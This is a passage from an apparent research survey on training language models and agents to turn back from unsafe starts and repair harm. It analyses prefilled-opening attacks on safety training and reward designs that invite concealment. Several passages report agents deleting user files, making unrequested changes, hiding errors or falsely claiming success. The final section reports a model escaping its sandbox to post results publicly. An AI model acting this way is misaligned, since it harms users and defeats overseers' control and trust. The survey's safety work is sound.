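| Zhang and colleagues | The current model | Reward for correct and well-formed calls, including after an error message | Tasks completed after at least one error |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Faults inserted in the tools | Recoveries written by GPT-5 | Failures recovered, and false claims of success |

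None of them reports harm to the environment separately from task success. Even the recovery rate that Zhang and colleagues use counts an error as recovered if the task eventually succeeds, whatever harm the agent did along the way. Counting false claims of success helps measure harm, but it covers only the agent's reports and not its actions.

The yamllint run shows that a successful task can include unwanted changes. After fixing the original fault, the expert extended the script it had used to reproduce that fault and found that the pattern "ign-trail" did not match a file called "ign-trail.yaml". It then appears to have loosened yamllint's matching rules until the script gave the result it wanted. The issue had not asked for this change, which could stop yamllint from checking some files for users who rely on exact names. The expert had also created this script and a second one in the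 project folder, and the transcript shows no step that deletes either. The run still became training data because all the unit tests passed.

Leftover scripts are harmless, and a reviewer might catch the looser matching. An agent with access to a live database or a customer's account could do much more harm and still complete its task. Stricter tests would catch some of this. A benchmark that compares the final database with the intended one would fail an agent that cancelled the wrong order, but it would give the same score to an agent that did nothing. If that score is the only reward, training won't favor the harmless failure or teach the agent to limit the damage once it can no longer complete the task.

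## Training models to turn back from an unsafe start

A model can also do harm by starting to help with a request it should refuse. Several teams have trained models to turn back after such a start, and a few compared imitation with reinforcement learning.

Researchers usually put a harmful or flawed opening into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and train the model to continue safely. This resembles the arithmetic experiments with inserted errors. Attackers sometimes insert harmful openings too, because some interfaces let a user write the first words of the reply.

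Turning back from an unsafe start is in one way easier than fixing a wrong answer, because once the model recognises that it should stop, it only has to write a refusal rather than solve the problem again. But an attacker can choose an opening that the model would never have written itself.

### Three outcomes that one score can hide

A safe result can come about in different ways, and studies often mix them:

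- Never starting means that the response is safe from its first word.
- Stopping midway means that the model begins something unsafe and then turns back.
- Repairing means that the model undoes or limits harm that its earlier output has already caused.

Most studies report the share of harmful requests that end in an unsafe response. If s is the chance of an unsafe start and c is the chance that the model turns back after one, that share is

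s × (1 − c).

A model that starts unsafely 2% of the time and never turns back gets the same 2% score as a model that starts unsafely 40% of the time and turns back in 95% of those cases. A test that supplies the unsafe opening sets s, the rate of unsafe starts, to 1 and so measures c, the rate of turning back, but only for openings like the supplied ones. The formula does not include repair.

### Why ordinary safety training can stop at the first few words

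Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the team started the model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

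A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to open a refusal. The probability of a harmful response h with first token h₁ is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can push the probability of a harmful opening, h₁, to zero while leaving the probability of a harmful continuation after h₁ close to 1. An attacker who supplies h₁ then bypasses the only probability that training changed. When given five harmful tokens as the start of its answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to answer harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

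Qi and colleagues explain why neither fine-tuning on written examples nor reinforcement learning by itself teaches a model to turn back from an unsafe start. People who write fine-tuning examples don't naturally begin answering a request and then refuse it partway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

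If someone else can write the opening of a model's response, the model's own rollouts miss some of the situations it will face. This weakness of on-policy data did not come up with mathematics or code, where the mistakes a model would face in use were its own. Adding openings from another source can fill the gap.

### Recorded refusals after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each example has a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. Half the time k was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The refusal begins abruptly, often in the middle of a sentence, and the loss is computed only on the refusal. The team mixed 256 of these examples with the model's own earlier answers to harmless instructions so that the model would keep its other abilities.

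| Attack on the 330 requests | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recorded examples worked very well when the test supplied the opening. The last two rows are weaker evidence of turning back, because in those attacks the model writes its own opening. Half of the training examples were plain refusals with no harmful opening, so the model may simply have started unsafely less often.

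Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a deliberately misaligned model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of these answers as openings. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 model with this kind of recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. Without the training, it refused in at most 1.3%.

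The team's conclusion that recovery training merely moves the point of failure deeper into the response seems a little harsh. If the model followed the original recipe, its training openings were never longer than 100 tokens, yet it still turned back about half the time after 500. The test also counted only set refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss a model that turned back later or without such a phrase. Still, a model that continues a harmful answer four or five times in ten is not safe against this attack.

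The same study gives a reason why 256 examples could achieve so much. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, many models reconsidered and refused, without further training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but more than 95% of the time with the marker, even after 500 tokens. Tsui similarly found that the word "Wait" led models to correct errors they had let stand. The models could already recognise the problem but did not act on it, and recorded traces have worked best in such cases.

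### A token that throws the response away

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a special reset token to the model's vocabulary so that the model could discard the start of its response. When the model writes this token, the user sees only the part of the response that follows it, but the model can still read the earlier part.

Training had two stages, both with recorded responses. In the supervised stage, the model saw a request and part of an unsafe answer, and learned to write the reset token followed by a safe answer. The next stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The team built two kinds of pair:

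- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer was preferred to the complete unsafe answer.
- A complete safe answer was preferred to one that began safely, reset, and then became unsafe.

They tested the models on 1,033 harmful requests, with no supplied openings:

| Model and training | Replies with a reset | Unsafe final responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SFT | – | 10.6% |
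| Gemma-2-2B, SFT with resets | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SFT and DPO | – | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT and DPO with resets | 60.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary SFT | – | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT with resets | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary SFT and DPO | – | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT and DPO with resets | 49.9% | 1.5% |

After imitation training alone, Llama reset only about twice in the whole test, and both models' improvements were small enough to be noise. DPO made resets common, and unsafe responses then fell by about four standard errors or more for each model.

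The DPO formula suggests why the comparison helps. Its loss depends on

log [π(A) / π₀(A)] − log [π(B) / π₀(B)],

where A is the preferred response, B is the other one and π₀ is the model before this stage. If A and B share the same unsafe opening, its probability appears in both terms and cancels. Such a pair therefore makes a reset more likely after the opening without directly making the opening itself more likely. The model learns from a choice between resetting and continuing in the same situation.

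This did not require fresh rollouts, so the failure of imitation alone does not show that a model needs on-policy reinforcement learning. Preference training on recorded pairs can also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged DPO in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 averaged 9.0 for staged DPO and 3.3 for standard DPO.

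Llama without resets gave unsafe responses to 5.2% of the requests, yet the version with resets reset in 49.9% of its replies. Most of those resets probably interrupted replies that would have ended safely anyway, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge such false alarms. In one of their examples, the model wrote only "Sure," before it reset, which is closer to a slightly late refusal than to stopping in the middle of something harmful.

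Llama's unsafe responses fell from 85.0% to 2.6% when an attacker supplied the opening. Attacks that disguised the request in a long, elaborate prompt were harder to stop. Gemma reset in only 23.5% of those cases, and its unsafe responses fell from 82.0% to 60.0%. The team suggests these prompts were too different from anything in training.

### Flawed openings with a reward for the ending

Reasoning models produce more text in which an attacker's interference or the model's own early mistake can lead to an unsafe answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continue from the first 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning. Its share of safe answers to 313 harmful requests fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

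Their training method, RECAP, uses such openings in reinforcement learning:

1. Another model writes flawed reasoning in advance. For a harmful request, the reasoning heads towards helping. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, it heads towards a needless refusal.
2. For half of these requests, the first 500 words of the flawed reasoning go into the learner's own reasoning.
3. The learner writes 16 continuations, each ending in a final answer.
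4. A reward model scores the final answer for safety or helpfulness, and the update changes only the probabilities of the learner's own text.

The opening is off-policy and stays fixed throughout training, but the continuation is on-policy because the current model writes it. RECAP therefore belongs in the upper right cell of the first section's table, where a model practises on recorded mistakes and learns by reward. Nobody has to write the recovery in advance, so the model can find one that suits it.

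The results for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Safe on harmful requests | Safe after a flawed opening | Safe on disguised requests | Helpful on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% |
| SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| SFT and DPO with a reset token | 84.4% | 67.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
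| Reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

The last two rows differ only in whether training included flawed openings. Including them raised safety by 19.5 points when the test also began the response with a flawed opening. It also improved safety on disguised requests, where the test supplied no opening. Three human annotators scored 250 responses to direct or disguised requests, all without a supplied opening, and also rated RECAP safer, 92.8% to 82.0%.

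The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because, although both used the same prompts, the supervised version may not have seen the flawed openings. The most informative comparison would be a model that imitates recorded recoveries from the same openings that RECAP uses. The reset-token row is the closest to this, and two of that method's developers also worked on RECAP, so they knew how to train it. But that method recovers differently, and it had done much better when the opening was in an ordinary reply instead of a chain of reasoning.

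RECAP succeeded with old openings, which seems to conflict with SCoRe, whose gain nearly disappeared without fresh first attempts. The difference is probably partly because RECAP's safety test also supplies openings, so training and testing match. The source of the openings also mattered little, since Qwen3-4B was safe after a flawed opening 99.7% of the time whether its training openings came from a Qwen-based model or a Llama model. Turning back from harmful reasoning may require much the same judgement whoever wrote it, while fixing a calculation depends on finding a particular slip. Peng and colleagues expect mathematics to be harder and leave open which flawed traces would be useful there.

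Two variations help separate learning to avoid an unsafe start from learning to turn back from one. When the team added flawed openings to all the harmful training requests instead of half, the model became less safe, which they think happened because it never practised starting safely. When they supplied safe reasoning as the opening, the model did worse than with no supplied openings, because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning.

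A model trained with RECAP may still learn a shortcut. Every opening supplied in training leads toward the wrong response, so the model could earn high rewards by always reversing the reasoning it is given. The high score on harmless requests shows that the model doesn't refuse everything, but only a test with sound openings could show whether it reverses those too.

### Adding rewards to imitation

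*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its model can delete just the last part of a reply. The model writes one token that names the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to remove, then continues from the text that remains. An earlier paper, *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), had argued that it is wasteful to discard pages of good text because of one toxic sentence.

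The team first used imitation to teach the model to turn back. They took safe answers from the model they were going to train, inserted a harmful passage into each at a plausible place, and trained the model to remove it and continue the original answer. The published formula leaves the harmful passage out of the context, probably by mistake, since that would teach the model to turn back after safe text. They then added reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, judged by another language model, and kept the imitation loss at a low weight.

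Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the shares of successful attacks were:

| Training | Harmful material inserted after a harmless start | Ordinary harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Imitation of deletions | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Imitation of deletions, then rewards | 3–7% | 1–2% |

The training data were made by inserting harmful text, and imitation alone worked as well as imitation plus rewards when an attacker did the same. On ordinary requests, where the model writes the unsafe text itself, imitation alone did much worse. Distribution mismatch would produce this pattern, which Wu and colleagues also found with arithmetic.

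The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training signal, because the version with rewards also trained for longer (550 extra GPU-hours on top of 250) and practiced on its own current mistakes. Imitating good deletions of those same mistakes might have closed part of the gap. *STAR-S* (2026) uses a similar approach, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on safety reasoning from its latest version and leaving the flawed beginning out of the loss, much as RISE does for mathematics.

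*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares fine-tuning on recorded safety traces with reinforcement learning for reasoning models, without giving the models an opening to continue from. Fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised the safety score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same traces raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. This is evidence that recorded safety traces transfer poorly between models, though Granite also started with a higher score. In a first comparison on the distilled model, reinforcement learning with the same data improved both safety and mathematics more than fine-tuning did. But the tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they can't show whether either method taught a model to turn back from an unsafe start.

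### When the unsafe step is the model's own

A direct test of recovery would collect unsafe starts that the trained model wrote itself and count how many end safely. Sel and colleagues came closest to this. When they blocked the tokens that let a model delete text, its rate of unsafe responses rose from 1% to 18%. If blocking the tokens changed nothing else, the model started unsafely in about 18% of cases and turned back in 17 of every 18 of those cases.

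The instruction-tuned model had a rate of 24%, so only about 6 points of the improvement came from never starting an unsafe response. Sel and colleagues suggest that rewards also taught the model to avoid unsafe text in the first place, but on these figures most of the benefit came from going back after an unsafe start. When they blocked deletions only in the middle of a response, the rate rose to 7%, so many of the corrections probably happened near the beginning.

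Their rewards help explain this:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes safe text | −0.5 |
| Writes unsafe text and leaves it | −1 |

If the model continues well after a deletion with probability q, an unsafe start followed by a deletion earns an average reward of 1.2q − 0.2. At q = 0.95 that is 0.94, only 0.06 less than a safe start earns. So small a difference is perhaps acceptable for a chatbot that deletes text before anyone sees it. Jia and colleagues apply the reward to the reasoning as well as the answer, and they report that training suppressed unsafe exploration in the reasoning. A reward that penalizes unsafe starts probably trains the model to avoid them.

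RECAP's reward depends only on the final answer, so the model is not penalized for harmful text in its reasoning if the answer is safe. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports this weakness in standard reinforcement learning methods, which made final outputs safe but left the reasoning before them unsafe. Unsafe reasoning is a problem wherever users can read it.

Peng and colleagues also counted how often models reconsidered their reasoning without a supplied opening. On disguised requests, the rate was 74.2% with RECAP and 43.9% with plain reinforcement learning. In one case, the model worked out that a request with odd characters was asking for a weapon part, and then decided against helping. These rates don't show how often models recovered from unsafe reasoning, because they include cases in which the earlier reasoning was already safe. Kang and colleagues also found that most reflection in mathematics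 left the answer unchanged.

None of these experiments tested repair, because the models only wrote text and had no tools, so there were no actions to undo. Deleting a passage works only because the software can hold the text back until the model has finished checking it. If the user has already read half of a set of harmful instructions, a refusal withholds only the other half.

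## Designing recovery training for agents whose mistakes have consequences

Once an agent's mistake has changed something outside its own text, a refusal or a new answer no longer fixes it. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said the most common cause was that the model tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's home directory, at a temporary folder and deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports "a handful" of cases, in a mode that gave the model full access with no sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach).

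A simpler accident of the same kind is a useful running example. A user asks an agent to clear old build files out of a code repository. The agent deletes a folder called "data" because it assumes the folder is generated output. The folder also held a week of hand-labelled examples that nobody had saved in Git, the system that keeps the repository's history.

### What the mathematics and code experiments take for granted

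The earlier experiments relied on several conditions that this agent lacks. One is that a failed first attempt left the task unchanged, whereas the deletion leaves this agent with a new and harder task. The case for training on current mistakes still holds, and is probably stronger, because an agent's errors also determine the state it has to work in. But judging a method only by its last attempt is no longer sound. SCoRe's first programs on HumanEval were slightly worse, which hardly mattered because its revisions more than made up for them. Better revisions might not make up for worse first attempts if those attempts delete folders.

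Verification was also easy in the experiments, because the verifier only had to compare two final answers. Checking a cleaned repository is much harder, because it requires specifying which files should still exist. Reinforcement learning can still work, but it will teach the agent to avoid only the harms that the verifier covers. DAgger-style expert corrections depend less on a verifier.

Errors in those experiments harmed nobody, so fixing a wrong answer and breaking a correct one had equal weight. The same accounting works for agents if each outcome is weighted by its consequences. But a badly designed correction bonus can encourage deliberate mistakes, which would only waste computation in such experiments but are dangerous when an agent's actions can cause harm.

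Finally, RISE and SCoRe always asked the model for a revision, but an agent that has just deleted a folder gets no such request. Their fix rates are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would start a repair unprompted. Tsui's finding that models leave errors uncorrected in their own replies is more relevant, and it is discouraging. Developers can partly make up for the missing prompt by inserting a neutral request to check at fixed points, such as after every deletion, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

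### The parts of a safe recovery

Safe recovery stops the harm, undoes what the agent can undo, stays within the agent's permissions and reports what happened. In the example, the agent would have to:

- notice that "data" contained more than build output, perhaps because a test can't find a file,
- stop deleting, and avoid writing to the disk in ways that could make the lost files harder to recover,
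- restore what it can with the access that the user has given it, and
- report which files it deleted, which it restored and which are still missing.

An agent may notice an error and still carry on. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that in 71% of successful runs the agent had recovered from at least one error. Recovery depended more on whether the agent acted on what it saw than on whether the error was visible.

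Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: a full record of that state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Git keeps a full record of the saved files in "data" but not of the labelled examples. If a nightly backup is on a server that the agent has no right to use, the agent should ask the owner, because using an administrator's password that it happens to find would be a second violation.

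Restoring the old state can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had since changed. Restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but erased the later changes. A merge kept the later changes when they were in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits unresolved. These were small tests on artificial files, but the problem is general. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat an outside action, such as sending a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

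An agent's attempt to fix a fault can do more harm than the fault itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which stuck search processes made every command hang. The model responded with a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The system's settings permitted the command, so "within permission" has to mean within what the user authorised, which is usually much less than what the system allows.

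### What people want from a recovery

Several repairs may be possible, and people may disagree about which is best. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied these preferences and built a benchmark, BackBench, to compare recoveries. Its 50 tasks run on a virtual Ubuntu desktop and appear to be 25 damaged starting states, each used once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. The tasks cover lost access to a system, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security failures. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the error. By Waghmare and Sufi's conditions this is only a partial recovery, because people may already have read the file.

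To learn what people value, the team showed 230 participants written scenarios with two recovery plans each, and collected 1,130 comparisons. The participants rated every plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and then chose one. The team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each rating changes the odds of a choice while the other ratings stay the same:

| One extra point for | Odds that people choose the plan |
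|---|---|
| Speed | × 1.29 |
| Focus on the core problem | × 1.28 |
| Comprehensiveness | × 0.73 |

The other five qualities, including communication, respect for the user's choices and avoidance of side harms, had no clear effect overall. Communication and user choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support and access to accounts.

The result for comprehensiveness is odd. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that thorough plans may seem slow or complex, but the regression already controls for speed and focus. Overlap between the ratings may partly explain this, since a thorough plan will often also score well on preventing a recurrence. Participants also disagreed a great deal. On 130 pairs that two participants judged, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans were equally popular, the two participants would have chosen the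 same plan 57.5% of the time.

The team then used these preferences to choose among recovery plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote ten for each task. A second model picked one. In one version, this was GPT-4.1, working from a written description of the eight qualities. In the other, it was a small reward model trained on the 1,130 comparisons. People who watched videos of the resulting recoveries preferred the reward model's picks to Claude alone about 67% of the time and GPT-4.1's picks about 61% of the time, which correspond to leads of 120 and 75 points on a chess-style rating scale. Both leads are statistically significant, but the difference between them is within the uncertainty.

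Claude on its own received no plan, so some of the benefit may come from planning ahead rather than from human preferences. Testing a version that followed one of its ten plans at random would have separated these two effects. The ratings are also relative, so they don't show how often the agent removed the harm.

BackBench covers only part of safe recovery. The agent is told that it has caused harm, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would notice on its own. It is also given the computer's administrator password and invited to use it, so it rarely has to consider whether it has permission to act. The team did not train the agent itself. People's preferences are useful for choosing between repairs, but communication had no clear effect on them, so a reward based on them would give an agent little reason to report what it did.

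### Paying for repairs without paying for messes

The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from a paper. Let R be the reward for completing the task and h the cost of an error that the agent fully repairs, such as lost time and the risk it ran. Let H be the larger cost of leaving the damage in place, and b a bonus for repairing it. With R = 10, h = 4 and H = 20, the agent earns:

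| What happens | Reward | With b = 2 | With b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | R | 10 | 10 |
| Error, then full repair | R − h + b | 8 | 12 |
| Error left in place | R − H | −10 | −10 |

With a bonus of 6, the agent gets the highest reward by deleting the folder and then restoring it. To prevent this, the bonus b must stay below h, the penalty for harm in the training reward. If the checker detects only half of the real harm, the limit on b is correspondingly lower.

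Repairs sometimes fail. If a repair succeeds with probability q and a failure leaves the full damage, an agent that errs and tries to repair earns on average

R + q(b − h) − (1 − q)H.

At b = 6 and q = 0.9, the reward is 10 + 1.8 − 2 = 9.8, slightly less than for an error-free run. At q = 0.95, it is 10.9. The same bonus therefore discourages deliberate errors early in training but encourages them once the agent repairs more than about 91% of its damage. Developers who test the reward only on an early version of the agent would miss this change. Keeping b below h is safe at any value of q.

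A bonus may not be necessary. With b = 0, an agent that has deleted the folder earns 6 for restoring it and −10 for doing nothing, so it already has a strong incentive to restore it. The bonus is mainly useful when the trainer can't measure lasting damage well, but that is also when it is hardest to know whether b is below h.

Some failed repairs add new damage. If a failure costs a further K, then with no bonus a repair is worth attempting only when

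q(H − h) > (1 − q)K.

With K = 60, q must exceed 60/76, or 79%. Below that, the agent should stop and leave the damage as it is. The threshold is higher if the agent can call a person who is likely to fix the problem. A reward that treats every request for help as a failure would train the agent to attempt risky repairs.

A large repair bonus is safer in practice runs that begin after the damage, because if training updates only the steps from that point on, the bonus can't directly reinforce the step that caused the damage. SCoRe similarly keeps the second attempt's reward from counting towards the first.

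### When hiding an error pays

The way a reward treats honest reports can also create bad incentives. Suppose a trainer deducts 3 points for an error that the agent reports and 10 for one that it hides and an audit finds. If audits find 20% of hidden errors, hiding costs an average of 2 points, so the agent does better by keeping quiet. Honesty pays only if

penalty for a reported error < chance of detection × penalty for a hidden error.

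The trainer could lower the first penalty to 1, or raise the average penalty for hiding an error to 4 by catching 40% of hidden errors in audits.

The problem is worse if a false claim of success also earns the task reward. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition for this case. If a deceptive agent gains V when its work is accepted and loses L when an audit catches it, and honest and false reports cost the same to write, then deception doesn't pay when

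chance of detection × (V + L) ≥ V.

With V and L both at 10, audits must catch at least half of the false reports if an honest report brings no extra penalty. If it also brings the 3-point penalty, the right side of the condition becomes V + 3, and audits must catch at least 65%.

In a sandbox, the trainer can compare the files before and after a run and catch nearly every false report. It therefore makes sense to penalize harm whether or not the agent reports it, and to add a separate penalty for hiding it. Any bonus for reporting harm would have to be smaller than the penalty for causing it, or the agent could increase its reward by causing harm and then reporting it.

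Concealment is common in current agents, even when the user doesn't deliberately push for it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found it in all 11 agents tested. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception under instructions that pressured the agent than under neutral ones, in all three kinds of task. In one coding case, the instructions warned of an immediate penalty for honestly reporting that the code was unmodified. They also urged the agent to report progress, so the case does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

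Rewarding only the outcome can make a model either more or less likely to admit its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times to combine four numbers into a target, with a reward based only on whether the answer was right. The share of problems solved ranged from 34.0% to 49.0% across runs, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. On average, the model admitted 62.8% of its failures, compared with 67.7% before this training, and ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below. How often the model admitted failure after training therefore depended largely on chance.

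Training can make honest reports of failure less likely even when no rule penalises them. An admission of failure appears only in a failed response, and the update makes everything in that response less likely, including the admission. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, protecting the admission from this effect raised disclosure by 19 points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that this protection reliably reduced variation between runs.

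A penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed responses did make them more alike, though the small model then solved fewer problems. Feng and colleagues also found that a neutral phrase appeared unpredictably when training left its use open, but when a clear rule had governed it, 19 of 20 runs still used it perfectly at the end of training. Both results suggest giving reports an explicit rule and their own reward. The tasks were short puzzles and the model was small, so agents that use tools need separate tests.

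### A training procedure

The steps below combine methods from the studies described so far. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

1. Build a sandbox with realistic files, permissions and other users, and save its full state at regular intervals.
2. Run the current agent on ordinary tasks. Compare the final state with the changes that the user authorised, and collect the runs with errors, including those that completed the task.
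3. Restore the states that followed those errors, some immediately afterwards and some several steps later, and let the agent continue.
4. If the agent sometimes repairs the damage, reward the repairs. If it almost never does, let an expert take over and train the agent on the expert's actions.
5. Mix in many runs with no error.
6. Repeat with the updated agent, because its errors will have changed.

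The first step requires saving more than the repository. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that coding agents also install packages, start services and fill databases, and a record of changed source files captures none of this. In the example, a copy of the Git history would lack the labelled examples, so the agent could never practise recovering from their loss.

The later starting points in the third step matter because an agent may notice its mistake only after building on it. By then it may have edited the tests so they no longer need the missing files, and restoring the folder would not fully undo the damage. In the fourth step, training should exclude the damaging actions themselves, as Lauffer and colleagues did with the student's turns before an expert took over.

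Training should include error-free runs because most real runs contain little to repair. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 runs involve a harmful error and the agent repairs 30 of them. If it also makes an unnecessary repair in 4% of the other 960 runs, it makes about 38 unnecessary repairs and only 30 useful ones. The error-free runs should include states that look wrong but aren't, such as a missing folder that the user deleted on purpose.

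OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. An agent trained only on damaged states could easily learn that any unexpected change is an error to undo.

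### The case for recorded demonstrations

Practice on the agent's own errors has two serious drawbacks. The team has to contain dangerous errors, and a capable agent may get out of its sandbox, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. Rare errors also take many runs to collect. If an agent wipes a production database once in 10,000 runs, a team would need about 5 million runs to gather 500 examples.

Recorded demonstrations avoid both problems. Engineers can write down how they handled a real data loss, or put a damaged copy of a system in a sandbox and record an expert repairing it. Vuddanti and colleagues had good results with recorded recoveries from tool faults, where the right response depends little on which model is acting. The same is true of some severe errors. If an agent publishes a password, for example, somebody has to revoke it and tell its owner, however the leak happened.

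Demonstrations are weaker at teaching an agent to notice its own errors. Wu and colleagues' models recognised inserted mistakes far more often than real ones, and an agent that deletes the "data" folder because it believes the folder is disposable has no obvious reason to doubt itself. One compromise is to start the agent in the dangerous state and let it find the repair itself, much as RECAP does with flawed reasoning. The tools can be simulated so that no real payment or email leaves the sandbox, though the agent may learn habits that suit the simulation better than the real tools. It is better to use fresh practice for common errors and demonstrations for rare, severe ones.

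### Tests before and after training

A single recovery rate can improve while the agent becomes more harmful. With the costs used earlier, suppose an agent makes 40 errors in 1,000 runs and repairs half of them. The total harm is 20 × 4 + 20 × 20 = 480. After training, it repairs 80% of its errors but makes 80 of them, and the total rises to 64 × 4 + 16 × 20 = 576. At least the following measures are therefore necessary:

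| Test | How to run it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from its own errors | Let the trained agent work until it errs, then follow the run to its end | Skill on old errors that does not carry over to new ones |
| Recovery from supplied errors | Start the old and new agents from the same damaged states | A change in recovery rate that comes only from easier or harder errors |
| Needless interventions | Use clean states, including some that look suspicious | Repairs to things that were not broken |
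| First-error rate | Count errors in ordinary runs before and after training | Carelessness, or deliberate errors for a repair bonus |
| Leftover side effects | Compare every change with what the user authorised | Damage behind a completed task |
| Truthful reporting | Compare the agent's final report with the actual state | Hidden errors and false claims of success |

*SWE-Residual* (2026) shows how to build a set of supplied states for coding agents. It ran three other agents on programming and command-line tasks, saved the states they left behind, had two people review each candidate, and started new agents from the reconstructed states. This tests how well an agent handles other agents' unfinished or faulty work, so it complements a test on the agent's own errors but can't replace it.

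*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a workable method for detecting side effects. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of authorised changes to emails, calendars and support tickets, and a program flags every other change. Across 11 models, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal on the 156 clear tasks also made an unauthorised change. The rate for all tasks was 12.8%, but this is a less fair measure because it includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the goal check passes automatically. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of all the tasks, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs respectively. For a recovery test, the list would also have to include the changes that a legitimate repair requires.

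An agent's reports of success need to be checked against the files or database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model, and that language models acting as judges often accepted a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done. If such a judge supplied the training reward, the agent could learn to write more confident messages.

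Severe errors are hard to test for because they are rare. If an agent makes none in 3,000 independent runs, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). At that rate, an agent in wide use would soon make one.

### A public upload in an internal evaluation

In 2026, OpenAI tested a model built to work for very long periods on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a new learning-rate schedule that led to a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got around the block on outside access and submitted its result publicly.

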